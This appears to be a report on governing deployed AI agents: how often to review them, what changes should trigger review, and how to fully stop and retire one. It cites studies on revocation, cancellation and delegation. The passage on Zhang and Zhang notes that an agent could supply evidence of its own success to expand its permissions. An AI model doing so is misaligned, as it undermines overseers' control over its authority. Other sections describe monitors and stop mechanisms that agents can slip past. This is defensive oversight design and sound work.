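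Requiring reviewers to give a reason for keeping an agent slows approval, and the specialists thought this could prompt people to reconsider. No experiment here tested the idea. One specialist said the insurer they work for had once required written reasons, and that one reviewer typed question marks into every box to get past the form. A company would probably do better to ask for a fact that someone can check, such as the name of a colleague who used the agent's output last month, and then call a few of those colleagues.

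Independent reviewers don't have the owner's reasons to approve, but they often know less than the owner. The system administrator who approved access for departed employees was independent of them, which was part of the problem. It is sensible for the owner to supply the records, a user of the agent's output to confirm that it is still needed, and someone outside the department to decide. None of the access studies compared independent reviewers with owners, so the case for independence is based on incentives rather than measured results.

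Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a company record who or what each checker is, what evidence it gets, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails. Such a record exposes some arrangements that are independent only in name. If the invoice agent writes the summary the outside reviewer reads, the reviewer may never learn about the payments the agent left out.

Another popular recommendation is to review fewer items per session. In Baumer's experiment, people who took longer tended to find the task more frustrating, but they weren't less accurate. Everyone had the same 160 items, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have decided better with 40 at a time. Grouping items may help more than shortening the list. If an owner has left and nobody wants her 12 agents, one decision to retire them all is easier than 12 separate ones.

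Review time is a weak guide to review quality, except when reviews are extremely fast. Baumer's participants spent an average of 22 minutes on 160 permissions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, a company with 2,000 agents could complete its 4,000 yearly reviews in roughly nine hours instead of 2,000 hours. The six participants who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than average. They scored 77.1% on the researchers' accuracy measure, while approving everything would have scored 87.2%. Six people are too few to set a firm minimum time, but a company could ask someone to recheck the fastest reviews.

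It could also ask reviewers how well they think they did. In the experiment, students' answers matched their accuracy fairly closely (a correlation of 0.61). Managers who expect to be judged on the answer may be less candid.

AI can assist by recommending an answer or by looking for mistakes afterwards. Baumer and colleagues estimated the value of recommendations by regrouping their existing data rather than running a separate experiment. When the preselected answer happened to be correct, 17.8% of the permissions people kept were excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong. Correct answers therefore helped somewhat, but people who were shown them still made many mistakes. However, participants had no reason to think that the preselected answers came from a knowledgeable system.

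Researchers tested the other approach on the European company's 71,464 decisions. They trained a model of each reviewer and had the models vote on one another's decisions. At first the models approved nearly everything, because they had learned from reviewers who did the same. The researchers then gave more weight to models with experience of similar cases. On one large application, the weighted vote questioned 33 of 34,744 approvals, and experts agreed that 30 were wrong.

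That is an impressive success rate for the cases it questioned, but nobody knows how many bad approvals it missed. If 5% of the approvals were wrong, that would be more than 1,700, and the model found fewer than 2% of them. The researchers had deliberately set it to question few approvals. A newer language model could read an agent's instructions and history, which this system couldn't do, but none of these studies tested one on agent renewals. The model that runs the agent would be a poor first choice of reviewer, since it would probably make the same mistakes as the agent.

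Planting known bad items among the real ones is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. A company might add three fictitious agents to a manager's list, each with an obvious defect such as an owner who left two years ago. Baumer's participants, working without preselected answers, caught about three quarters of the excessive permissions. If a manager catches planted agents at the same rate, and each catch is independent, he will miss all three only about 1.6% of the time (0.25³). He would miss a single planted agent a quarter of the time, so that miss would be weak evidence of carelessness.

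Baumer and colleagues used known bad items to measure their participants, which shows that planted items can work as a test. They didn't examine whether such items make managers more careful in later reviews. Managers may also resent being tricked, so the company should announce the practice in advance and use the results first to fix confusing forms and overly long lists. The planted agents should have no working credentials, so that approving one by mistake grants no access.

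## How often to review, and what else should trigger a review

Even a careful manager who reviews the invoice agent once a year could take nine months to notice that it had stopped asking about small payments. A weekly review would catch the change within days, but at half an hour each, weekly reviews would take 26 hours a year for one agent. Engineers face the same tradeoff when deciding how often to inspect equipment, and they have studied it mathematically since the 1960s.

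### An interval from the classical inspection problem

Some equipment, such as a backup generator, can break without anyone noticing until someone tests it or the power goes out. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the best-known model of this problem in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) explains that the model has two costs, a fixed one for each inspection and another that grows for as long as a failure goes undetected. The best schedule minimizes the expected total.

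Like the broken generator, an unneeded agent can go unnoticed, because it can keep finishing its runs without an error. Suppose agents become unneeded or unsafe at a rate of r a year, and each then loses h dollars a year until someone catches it. A review costs c in staff time and has a probability p of wrongly stopping a needed agent, which costs K.

If the company reviews each agent every T years, it holds 1/T reviews a year, at an average cost of c + pK each. An agent can go wrong at any time between two reviews, so on average the next review is T/2 years away. The yearly cost per agent is therefore about

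(c + pK)/T + rhT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2(c + pK) / (rh))

If reviews never stop an agent that is still needed, this is the square-root rule that Kaio and Osaki give for equipment with a constant failure rate.

For example, let a half-hour review cost $50, and let 2% of reviews wrongly stop a needed agent at a cost of $5,000. Let r be 0.3, which means that about a quarter of agents go wrong within a year, and let each of those lose $4,000 a year. A review then costs $150 on average, including the risk of a mistaken stop, and the best interval is

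T = √(2 × 150 / (0.3 × 4,000)) = 0.5 years

Reviews every six months cost $300 a year per agent, and losses between reviews come to another $300, for a total of $600. These inputs are only illustrative, and the answer depends on them:

| Change to the example | Best interval | Yearly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 years | $600 |
| Reviews never stop a needed agent | 0.29 years | $346 |
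| A mistaken stop costs $500 | 0.32 years | $379 |
| An agent that has gone wrong loses $1,000 a year | 1.00 year | $300 |

Mistaken stops make up two-thirds of the cost of a review in the original example, so if the company can restart an agent quickly and cheaply, it can afford to review its agents more often. The last row is a reason to give agents different review intervals, since a forgotten newsletter agent loses the company much less than a forgotten payment agent.

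Few companies will know r or h accurately, but the cost changes slowly near the best interval. Reviewing twice as often, or half as often, raises it from $600 to $750. If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a six-month interval costs at most about 15% more than the best one. When the probability of failure is unknown, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that minimizes the worst-case expected cost.

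A company can also estimate r from its own reviews. If it reviews 200 agents after six months and finds 28 that it should stop or fix, r is about 0.3. The true rate will be higher if reviewers missed some.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that agents go wrong at a constant rate, but this matters little if the company adjusts the interval as the rate changes. Kaio and Osaki tested their square-root rule on equipment that fails more often as it ages. The interval between inspections shrank from 114 units of time to 67, and the total cost was less than 0.5% higher than with the best possible schedule.

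A more serious problem is that reviewers miss faults. If they miss a fault with probability b, Kaio and Osaki's analysis implies that the best interval is √((1 − b)/(1 + b)) times as long as it would be if they missed none. In the experiment on access reviews, participants without preselected answers missed about a quarter of the excessive permissions. At that rate, the best interval falls from six months to about four and a half, and the yearly cost rises to $775.

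That adjustment helps only if each review is a new chance to catch the fault. A manager who approves "svc-fin-07" because he doesn't recognize the name will probably approve it again four months later. More frequent reviews would then only add to the cost, and the company should change the reviewer or the evidence provided instead.

Some reviews miss so many faults that they aren't worth holding. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* bases the decision whether to inspect on the cost of failures and the chance of detecting them. In the example, an agent has about a 14% chance of having gone wrong six months after its last review. If the reviewer notices three-quarters of faults, a $150 review is worthwhile if catching a bad agent saves more than about $1,440. If the reviewer notices only a tenth, catching one has to save more than about $10,800, or nearly three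 years of losses.

The formula also assumes steady losses, so it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an agent that has gone wrong has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. This adds $2,000 a year to its expected losses, which shortens the formula's review interval from six months to about five. Reviewing a month sooner gives little protection. Knight Capital's unused function did its damage in 45 minutes, so once it started, even weekly reviews would probably have come too late. A limit on how much the agent can pay out in one night would help much more.

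Finally, the formula applies to one agent at a time, but one event can affect many. If a change at the company's bank makes 60 agents unsafe on the same day, staggered six-month reviews will take about three months to reach the first 30. The company should review all 60 that week, which it can do only if its registry shows which agents use the bank connection.

### Events that should bring a review forward

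The company often knows about a change on the day it happens, so it needn't wait for the next scheduled review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists events that can justify revoking an agent's credentials, including a changed prompt or model, a leaked credential, corrupted memory and an unusual pattern of tool calls. It also distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it. A company can suspend an agent during an investigation and restart it afterwards.

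No study has established the best response to each event, but these would be reasonable:

| Event | What the reviewer should ask | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New owner | Can she explain the agent and stop it? | Let it run for a short fixed period while she decides |
| New purpose | Would the approver have accepted this job? | Require approval before the new work starts |
| New model version | Does it still handle the test cases correctly? | Test it before switching |
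| New tool or permission | What is the worst the agent could now do? | Block the addition until someone approves it |
| Incident | Could it happen again tonight? | Suspend the risky actions at once |
| Long disuse | Does anyone expect to need it again? | Ask the owner, and stop the agent if nobody answers |

If these reviews catch half of the agents that go wrong, scheduled reviews have to catch only the other half. In the example, r falls to 0.15 and the best interval lengthens to about eight and a half months. But a narrow check shouldn't postpone the next full review, because someone who approves a new calendar tool for the invoice agent has not considered whether the company still needs the agent.

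Requiring a new approval after every small change would wear reviewers out. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose deciding in advance which changes leave an approval in force. The person who grants the approval lists the permitted kinds of change, and any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. That person also sets a ceiling on what the agent may do, and nothing that happens while the agent is running can raise it.

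Below the ceiling, the system can always reduce the agent's permissions, but it can increase them only if the agent meets conditions set in advance. For example, the manager could set a $500 ceiling on payments without confirmation and start the agent at zero. After three months in which colleagues corrected none of its payments, the limit could rise to $500. Raising it to $5,000 would require a new approval, even if the agent's record were perfect. Zhang and Zhang insist on this because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success, through its test results and run history, and could otherwise help justify an increase in its own permissions.

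An agent may need a review even when the agent itself hasn't changed. For example, an agent that moves from drafting payments to sending them keeps the same model and tools, but its mistakes become much harder to undo.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent in such a system can't exceed its ceiling if every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that correctly judges what each action could do. They haven't measured how often real systems meet those conditions.

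### Noticing that a tool has changed

A change can trigger a review only if the company notices it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes keeping a structured inventory of each agent's tools, credentials, memory and approval requirements. A program compares the new inventory with the old one and flags risky differences, such as a new tool that can delete data, a credential with wider access or disabled logging. This comparison would have caught the invoice agent's June change if the inventory had recorded that the agent no longer needed approval.

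An inventory can stay the same while a tool on it starts behaving differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*ProbeID*, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Over eleven weeks, seven of the tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers, three of them after the same version was reinstalled.

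That is 12% of the tools in less than three months. If changes were independent and equally likely for every tool, an agent with five such tools would have a 47% chance of at least one change in eleven weeks. The real chance may be lower, since tools on the same server may change together. Many changes may be harmless, but a company can't tell which if it doesn't know about them.

Chen and colleagues' method detects such changes by sending test requests to the tool. When the company approves a tool, the system records its answers to a large set of these requests. Later it secretly picks a random sample of them, resends it and compares the answers, ignoring details that are supposed to differ, such as timestamps. In one set of tests, 64 requests were enough to reject every replacement tool whose different behavior the requests could reveal. The method always accepted two other replacements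 because none of the requests tested the behavior that had changed.

In a separate experiment, researchers secretly replaced tools an agent was using. The replacements affected 15 of 16 tasks without the check and nine with it. The agent's measured success rate was the same either way, so a reviewer who looked only at how many tasks the agent completed would have missed the problem.

Companies also have to decide what an approval covers. Many systems record a digital fingerprint of one approved file and later check that the file hasn't changed. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied 20 public software projects, chosen because their approved files rely on other files. Out of 542 sets of changes that affected a file the approved job reads, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so checking that file alone would miss them. The share would be lower in simpler projects.

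The invoice agent's settings file might point to a separate list of matching rules. If a colleague edits that list to accept price differences of 10% instead of 2%, the settings file stays the same, so the approval still appears current. In one of Hossen's demonstrations, a one-line edit cut the human approvals needed for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved file still passed.

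If the approval covered every file the job reads, about one in ten sets of changes in Hossen's sample would have required a new approval. At that rate, a project with 50 sets of changes a week would need five new approvals a week, enough for people to start approving them by habit. A company could instead require a person's approval only for changes that affect permissions, spending limits or contact with outsiders, and check the rest with automated tests.

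The agent also shouldn't decide alone which files an approval covers. Hossen asked two coding agents to list these files. Their lists included every relevant file in 59 of 62 runs, but two lists for deploying cloud infrastructure left out all the files that described the infrastructure. Nothing in either list showed that it was incomplete. Hossen recommends instead using the deployment tool's record of what it reads, or a list that people maintain in the project.

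### Authority that depends on current evidence

Sometimes the evidence behind an approval no longer fits the agent's work, even though the agent, its tools and its files haven't changed. Suppose the manager approved the invoice agent after it handled 500 US invoices correctly. The company then buys a Mexican business, and invoices in Spanish and pesos start to arrive. The earlier result is still valid for US invoices, but it is weak evidence that the agent can handle the new ones.

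*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the question of whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to current conditions. The paper's system records the evidence for each permission and the assumptions behind that evidence. When an assumption fails, the system re-evaluates the permissions that rely on it. The invoice agent, for example, might need confirmation for Mexican invoices until the company has tested it on them, but continue to handle US invoices as before.

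Each time an agent's authority changes, the system assigns the new authority a new version number. Every approved action carries the number that was current at approval, and the enforcement point refuses actions with an old number. This prevents an agent from using an approval from before the change to make a payment that has been waiting in a queue.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated stock-trading agent. When the market moved into conditions that the original evaluation had not covered, the prototype cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and ended its permission to trade live. It restored the agent's earlier authority when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's color theme did not. In another test, the prototype rejected an order approved under an old version number before the order reached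 the simulated broker.

The same evidence can lead to different decisions, so a company still has to decide how much risk to accept. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the trading agent kept its live access and a $5,000 limit after the same change in the market.

These tests show that the prototype follows its rules in one simulated setting, but not that a company could write good rules for hundreds of agents. The system reacts only to assumptions that somebody has already recorded. If nobody had noted that the invoice agent's tests covered only US invoices, the first invoice from Mexico would not have triggered anything.

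### Periodic and continuous review

Supporters of continuous review argue that a yearly decision goes out of date almost immediately, and the US government's move toward ongoing authorization reflects the same concern. Kaul and colleagues apply this thinking to scheduled agents by proposing a standing delegation, in which the system issues a new credential for each run based on the owner's latest rules.

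The design then checks each action against the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and the outside service's description of what the action would do, and applies the strictest result. If the owner's rules require a person to approve a payment, that person can let it proceed but cannot expand the agent's permissions. Kaul and colleagues have not yet tested these checks. They plan to remove them in different combinations and count how many forbidden actions get through.

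Such checks could have caught the invoice agent's June change immediately, but they would not have caught its loss of purpose the following May, because having nothing to match did not break any rules.

A company can partly fix this by monitoring use as well as behavior. If colleagues release none of the agent's payments for two weeks, the system could prompt the owner to confirm that she still needs it. Monitoring use works less well when people keep using something out of habit. An agent might send a sales summary every Friday to 30 people, 20 of whom open it, even though a new dashboard shows the same figures. Someone has to compare the two and decide whether the summary is still worth producing.

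Continuous checks can catch a new tool or an unusual payment the same day, while a periodic decision makes someone consider whether the company still wants the agent. Companies should therefore use both, and they shouldn't let a run of successful checks extend the expiry date.

### When a supplier retires the model

A model's retirement can force a company to review an agent on a date it didn't choose. AI developers regularly shut down older models. Requests to a retired model fail, so an agent set to use one stops working unless someone changes it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30. Its next retirement is Claude Opus 4.5, on January 22, 2027.

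OpenAI also notifies affected customers by email before a shutdown. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's schedule as quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum.

If the invoice agent runs on Opus 4.5, its owner has to act by January 22, about ten weeks before the approval expires on March 31. She will have to test a new model anyway, so it makes sense to do the full review then and schedule the next one from that date.

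A model's retirement can also expose forgotten agents. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the automation platform that existing workflows would fail when they ran if they still used Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4. The company running an agent can't extend that deadline, so an orphaned agent on such a model stops working because nobody updates it, and anyone who depends on it has a reason to complain.

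But an engineer can easily skip the review by replacing the old model's name in 40 agents at once, which leaves them all running on a model that nobody has tested for their work. This is another form of bulk extension, and it also makes their approvals stale. Some agents switch models without anyone editing their settings, because they use a general name that the supplier can point to a newer version. One developer in the OpenAI thread asked whether the general name for GPT-5 mini would keep working after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then use. A company that wants to choose when its agents change models should use dated versions where the supplier offers them.

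Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key. A company can use this export to find every agent still on Opus 4.5 and ask each agent's owner whether to move it to a new model or retire it. If nobody claims an agent by January 22, the company can let it fail, but should still revoke the agent's other credentials.

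## What it takes to stop an agent completely

When its model is retired, the invoice agent can no longer run, but its queued payments can still go out, its accounting login still works, and a sub-agent that uses a different model may keep running. People call many different actions "stopping" an agent, and most deal with only one of these four parts.

### Six ways to stop an agent

| Action | What it establishes | What may still happen |
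|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The platform won't start new runs for now | Someone can resume the agent, and its credentials still work elsewhere |
| Cancelling a task | The platform has accepted a request to stop that task | The task may finish anyway, and work it passed on can continue |
| Ending a process | One program on one machine has stopped | A trigger can start it again, and jobs on other machines continue |
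| Revoking a credential | The service that issued the credential no longer treats it as valid | Other credentials obtained with it may still work, and systems may complete work they have already accepted |
| Deleting an identity | Nobody can log in as that account | Triggers and sub-agents under other accounts continue, and old records may no longer show who did what |
| Decommissioning | The company has dealt with the agent's triggers, credentials, delegated work and stored data | Past payments stay paid, and people may keep habits they formed around the agent |

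Cancellation is the easiest of these to misread, because an administrator who sees "cancelled" knows only that the request arrived. Zhu and Wang point out that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, both treat cancelling a task as a request for cooperation. This is reasonable, because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop.

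### Actions that land after a reported stop

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether six open-source agent frameworks stop when they report a cancellation or a timeout. The tests used no language model, because they concerned the frameworks' own control code. Each test ran a tiny workflow with a tool that took some time and then wrote one log entry, which stood for an irreversible action such as sending an email. Khan cancelled the run or let a deadline pass while the tool was working, then checked whether the entry still appeared.

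| Framework | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action landed if the tool ran on a separate thread | Action landed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action landed if the tool ran on a separate thread | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action landed if the tool ran on a separate thread | Action landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action landed if the tool ran on a separate thread | No late action |
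| CrewAI | Action landed if the tool ran on a separate thread | Action landed, and only then did the framework report the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Action landed with any kind of tool | Action landed |

Each of the six frameworks therefore let an action take effect after a reported cancellation in at least one setup. In LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's, the same tool stopped cleanly if its programmer had written it in a form that Python can interrupt. JavaScript, which LangGraph.js uses, has no such form. Whether "cancel" works can depend on how someone wrote a tool years ago, which the person cancelling is unlikely to know.

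The timeout results vary more, partly because the tests differed. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from outside. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt.

Khan also tried Temporal, a system that records the steps of long-running work so that it can resume after a crash. A cancelled tool still completed its action unless it regularly reported back while working, because Temporal delivers cancellations in reply to those reports. Actions also took effect after timeouts. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviors, but a company that adopts such a system still has to handle them.

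These tests show that late actions can happen but don't measure how often they do. Khan found public bug reports of cancellation failures, which confirms that users run into them. The damage is usually limited to the action in progress, though for the invoice agent that could be a payment of several thousand dollars.

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks that run's later actions, even if the framework would otherwise carry them out. It blocked the late actions on all six frameworks. In a separate test, it added about a millisecond to each write. But SoundGate works only if the agent has no other way to act. If the invoice agent also had a login for the company's bank, it could still pay suppliers without going through SoundGate.

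### A queued payment that survives three stops

The late actions in Khan's tests came from a tool that was still running. Work can also leave the agent's machine before anyone stops it. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a cancelled task has already left a message in a queue, and the same thing could happen to the invoice agent:

1. At 2:10 in the morning, the agent matches an invoice for $4,180 and sends a message to the payment queue. The accounting system checks the agent's token and accepts the message.
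2. At 2:15, an administrator cancels the run, and the platform confirms the cancellation.
3. She revokes the agent's token. By 2:20, the agent's process has ended.
4. At nine, a colleague who hasn't heard about any of this releases the night's payments. The payment program reads the message and pays the supplier with its own credential.

All three confirmations were accurate. The task was cancelled, the token was invalid and the process was gone, but the payment program did not check any of these. If the company's new matching software has also paid the invoice, the supplier has been paid twice. The administrator could have prevented this by shutting down the payment program, but that would have stopped everyone else's payments too.

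Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that would find the message without shutting down everything around it. In plain terms, it has four steps.

1. End the old authority. The company records the moment at which the agent's authority ended. From then on, the agent can't get new credentials or delegate more work. This step alone doesn't stop a payment that already has permission.
2. Block that authority at every system that could act on it. The mailbox, the accounting system and the payment program each start refusing work that depends on it. They can't all start at the same instant, so each also lists what it accepted before its own block took effect.
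3. Account for work in transit. Every message that one system has sent to another needs its own number and a recorded outcome, which can be accepted, refused or expired.
4. Combine the evidence and answer "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

With the block in place, the payment program would reject the $4,180 payment at nine, provided the message records whose authority it relies on. If the money had gone out before the block took effect, the protocol would list the payment but wouldn't reverse it.

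Work in transit needs its own step because a message can be missed even when every system correctly reports that it has nothing left to do. The accounting system might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the payment program might report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Comparing the totals of messages sent and received isn't enough either, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

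The answer is "cannot tell" when evidence is missing. Suppose the agent also used a supplier's web portal that can't list pending orders. The administrator can't see whether an order is pending, and won't be able to next week either. Under the protocol, "cannot tell" never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed. The company has to get better evidence, perhaps by phoning the supplier, or cut the portal off from anything that matters.

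### What the 17 tests showed

Zhu and Wang built a small working version and ran 17 test cases, seven of which checked whether a late action would still go through.

| Situation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Late action accepted |
| Authority ended, but no block | 1 | Late action accepted; "not stopped" |
| Authority ended and blocked | 2 | Late action refused; "stopped" |
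| Restart, or a process with outdated information | 2 | Late action refused; "stopped" |
| Work moved to another valid authorization | 1 | "Stopped" for the old authority |
| Earlier actions fully accounted for | 1 | "Stopped" |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | "Not stopped" |
| A missing block, or a system that gives no evidence | 2 | "Cannot tell" |
| Attempts to misuse or repeat records | 4 | Handled as the rules require |

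The answer was "stopped" in six cases, "not stopped" in three and "cannot tell" in two. The other six cases tested cancellation alone or specific rules.

The first three rows are the most useful because they compare different ways of stopping the same kind of action. In each case, a worker program had scheduled the action before anyone intervened. Cancelling didn't prevent it, and neither did ending the authority. Only a block at the system that would have carried it out worked. Khan's gate relies on the same principle.

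All 17 results matched what Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program agreed with the results and rejected 44 records that the team had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the tested program follows its own rules, but the actions were harmless log entries, and the tests involved no outside service. Zhu and Wang also didn't measure what happens after revoking a token or ending a process, and rely on reasoning for those cases.

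The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the systems the agent's authority can reach. If the company's list leaves out a webhook, the company could get the answer "stopped" while the webhook still works. If one system on the list never responds, the company may never get that answer.

### Revocations that get stuck on the way

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a related problem on real servers. They divide a revocation into six stages:

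1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer queues a notice.
3. The receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. That server stores it.
5. Every gateway, the checkpoint in front of a tool, starts refusing the agent.
6. No forbidden action gets through.

A company that sees an acknowledgment has evidence only of the third stage.

In the experiment, eight gateways controlled access to files and a database, and two servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The team cut one server's connection to its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful to the sender. But its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 test calls, and every one of those calls changed a file or the database. When the connection worked, no calls got through.

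The proportion, about half, doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the team had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four gateways it cut off. In another test, a live agent chose its own calls. With the fault, the gateways let through 344 calls after the revocation, and these made 145 changes. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

An expiry date that the gateways already hold would limit the damage, as with leases on files. But the only direct way to find out whether a revocation worked is to try the old credential at each system.

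### When agents share work

A company may retire an agent that shares sub-agents with others. Suppose the invoice agent and a purchasing agent both use an agent that checks suppliers, which asks an agent at an outside data firm to confirm bank details. If the company revokes everything below the invoice agent, the purchasing department loses its supplier checks.

A company can also revoke too little. If only the invoice agent used the supplier checker, both the checker and the data firm's agent should lose their authority. A company that looks only at its own systems would revoke the checker's authority but leave the data firm's agent running.

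Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for which agents should lose their authority. Let R(G) be the set of agents that have authority because a chain of valid delegations connects them to someone entitled to grant it. Here G is the whole network of delegations, and e is the one that the company withdraws. The agents that should stop are

T(e) = R(G) − R(G without e)

When a company withdraws a delegation, the set T contains the agents whose chains of authorization all ran through it. For example, if the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the supplier checker, T is empty if the purchasing agent still uses the checker. Otherwise, T contains the checker and the data firm's agent.

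Retiring several agents at once can leave another agent running by mistake. If the invoice agent and the purchasing agent both retire on Friday, someone who considers each retirement separately will conclude that the checker still has another user, so nobody will revoke it. The company should first remove both delegations from the network and then see which agents remain connected. In simulated networks, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled batches.

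The team also replayed delegations from test workflows built in LangGraph. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid authorization. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases, while the rule above always preserved it. In another 880 cases, authority crossed from one organization to another, and revoking within only one organization missed agents every time. The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the counts don't show how common sharing is in real companies.

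The rule applies only when one valid authorization is enough to keep an agent running. If the company requires both the accounts and purchasing departments to approve the supplier checker, losing either approval should stop it.

If a shared agent is kept, the organization still has to decide what happens to the jobs it started for the retired agent. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, such a job can continue only if it is newly authorized on other grounds, and its scope can't grow. If the checker is halfway through checking a supplier for the invoice agent, it should drop the check unless purchasing authorizes it. Otherwise the retired agent's work could continue under another department's permission without anyone there having agreed to it.

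### A procedure for retiring the invoice agent

Suppose the company decides in June to retire the invoice agent because its new software matches invoices by itself. A sensible order would be:

1. Map the dependencies. List the agent's triggers, credentials, sub-agents and background scripts, and the people and systems that use its output. Check the logs and ask the colleagues who release its payments, since the registry may be incomplete.
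2. Name a replacement for each task. The new software matches invoices, but someone must also answer suppliers' questions about freight surcharges. Choose an exact handover time so that each invoice belongs to either the agent or the software.
3. Disable every trigger. This includes the nightly schedule, the mailbox webhook and any reminder jobs that the agent or its sub-agents created.
4. Finish or cancel the remaining work. Go through the queued payments one by one and decide whether to release each, cancel it or leave it to the new software.
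5. Revoke the credentials. Start with the service that issues them, so that the agent can't get new ones, and then block the old ones at each system. If other agents share an account, give them their own credentials first.
6. Settle the memory and records. Decide what to keep, what to delete and who will be responsible for whatever remains.
7. Watch for breakage. Wait through at least one month-end close, and through a quarter-end if the agent had any quarterly work.
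8. Verify the stop. Send a harmless request with the old token to every system, call the old webhook, and search the logs for new actions by the agent or its sub-agents.
9. Close the registry entry. Record who approved the retirement, when each step finished and what nobody could confirm.

Disabling the triggers before dealing with the queue keeps new work from arriving while someone sorts through the old. Revoking credentials comes later because the agent may need them to finish a half-completed job. Letting a run finish can also be safer than cancelling it, since a cancelled tool may still complete its action, and the records may then wrongly show that it didn't.

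If an outsider might control the agent, the company should reverse this order and block the agent's credentials at the accounting system first, accepting that some jobs will remain half finished. It can then work out which suppliers are still waiting for payment.

For some systems, the result of step 8 will be "cannot tell". The company could then mark the agent as retired with one open question, and give that question a named owner and a date. It shouldn't close the entry as if the result were "stopped".

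Nobody in these studies retired an agent from a working company, so this order is based on how individual failures happen. The most important steps will also differ between agents. An agent that only reads sales figures has no payments to sort out, but copies of its data may be harder to find.

If something breaks during step 7, the company may want to restore the agent from a saved copy. Ding and colleagues describe how a restored agent can send a slightly different version of a request it has already made. The receiving system then treats this as a new request and may pay the same bill again. Restoring the agent can also bring back a permission that somebody has revoked. The company should give the agent new credentials and a list of what it has already paid, and require a new approval for its return.

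### Memory and records after retirement

Deleting the agent's memory means clearing more than one folder. The invoice agent's note that a supplier's freight surcharges are fine might also be in a raw log, a summary, a search index and a sub-agent's notes. Ding and colleagues report research in which indirect questions brought back supposedly deleted information.

The analyst may not know what the agent stored, even if she built it. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries, 96% of which the AI system had created without a user asking it to remember anything. Whoever cleans up should therefore start by checking the storage rather than relying on what the analyst remembers.

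In one design that Ding and colleagues discuss, when someone deletes an original, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, then restores only what it has checked and found valid without the original. This requires a record of which summary came from which note. Many systems lose that record when they condense old notes to save space, and then nobody can reliably trace what was derived from a deleted note.

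Deletion also conflicts with keeping an audit trail. Some researchers propose logs that nobody can alter, so that an agent can't hide what it did. But if someone asks an organization to erase their personal details, it can't remove them from such a log.

A company can reduce this conflict by separating the two kinds of data before it retires the agent. It might keep a record of each payment, who released it and the instructions in force at the time, and delete the agent's working notes and copies of suppliers' emails. The law often determines how long the company must keep the payment records, but they should have their own end date.

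Handing the old agent's memory to its replacement may save months of learning, but it would also pass on the freight surcharge note, even though the contract behind it has ended. Someone should check each rule in the memory against current contracts before the replacement uses it.

The company can't delete every copy of the agent's output. Colleagues may have pasted some of it into spreadsheets, and suppliers still have the agent's emails. The company can tell people that it has retired the agent and correct the errors it knows about, but it can't honestly claim to have deleted everything.

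### Habits that outlast the agent

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) is named for what an AI system leaves behind in an organization after people stop using it. The term covers lost trust, responsibility that nobody has taken on, lost skills, distorted data, leftover procedures and unrepaired harm to particular people.

An accounts department could check for the most likely kinds with three of Frimpong's questions, slightly adapted. Could the staff match invoices by hand today? Do the supplier records still contain labels the agent created? Does any procedure still rely on the agent being there? For example, staff may have stopped looking closely at bills under $500 because the agent handled them, and may not start again once it is gone.

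In the best-documented case, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. According to official reports that year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. Officials' decisions caused much of this harm, but switching off the algorithm did not repair it.

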